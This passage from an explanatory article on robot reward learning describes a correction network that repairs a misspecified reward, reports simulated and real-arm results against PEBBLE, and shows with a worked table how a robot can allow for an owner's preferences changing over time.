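The robot can succeed even when the known reward is badly wrong. When the researchers reversed the reward's sign, the robot still reached 100 per cent success, because the correction network receives the known reward as an input and can learn to reverse it.

On a real arm, policies trained in simulation picked up a block and moved it to a target in 95 per cent of trials. PEBBLE's policies never succeeded after the same amount of training, though they came close on two easier tasks. A program generated the comparisons used in training these policies. In a separate simulated test, five people gave 400 answers, and the method again learned faster than PEBBLE. These experiments trained new policies, so they don't show how well a correction would repair a reward after deployment.

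### When the owner's preferences change

The score may also fail to match the owner's preferences because those preferences have changed. Suppose a careful owner demonstrates ten detours, then buys a waterproof laptop and starts going straight across. A robot that treats preferences as permanent gives the old demonstrations as much weight as the new ones.

The robot could instead assume a small chance, say 5 per cent, that the owner's preference has switched before each demonstration. Fisac and colleagues similarly give old evidence less weight when they estimate β. The table shows the probability that the owner is careful, at β = 1.

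| Demonstrations so far | Preferences never change | 5% chance of a switch each time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten detours | 99.9% | 95% |
| Then one direct trip | 99% | 70% |
| Then two | 98% | 36% |
| Then three | 93% | 14% |
| Then six | 18% | 2% |

The direct path becomes the better choice on average when this probability falls below 30 per cent. The robot that allows for change switches to that path after three direct trips, while the other needs six. But a few slips, or a few days when the owner was in a hurry, can also mislead the faster-switching robot more easily.

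If the owner adopts a stricter standard, engineers can update a neural reward model by giving recent judgements more weight or having people judge old attempts again. This matters for methods such as RECAP that keep training on all past attempts, because some attempts stored as successes would now count as failures.

The robot may also get no evidence of a change. If it always takes the detour, an owner who no longer cares about the laptop may not bother to correct it, and will then lose 0.6 on every trip. Asking the owner to compare the two paths again every few months would take very little effort.
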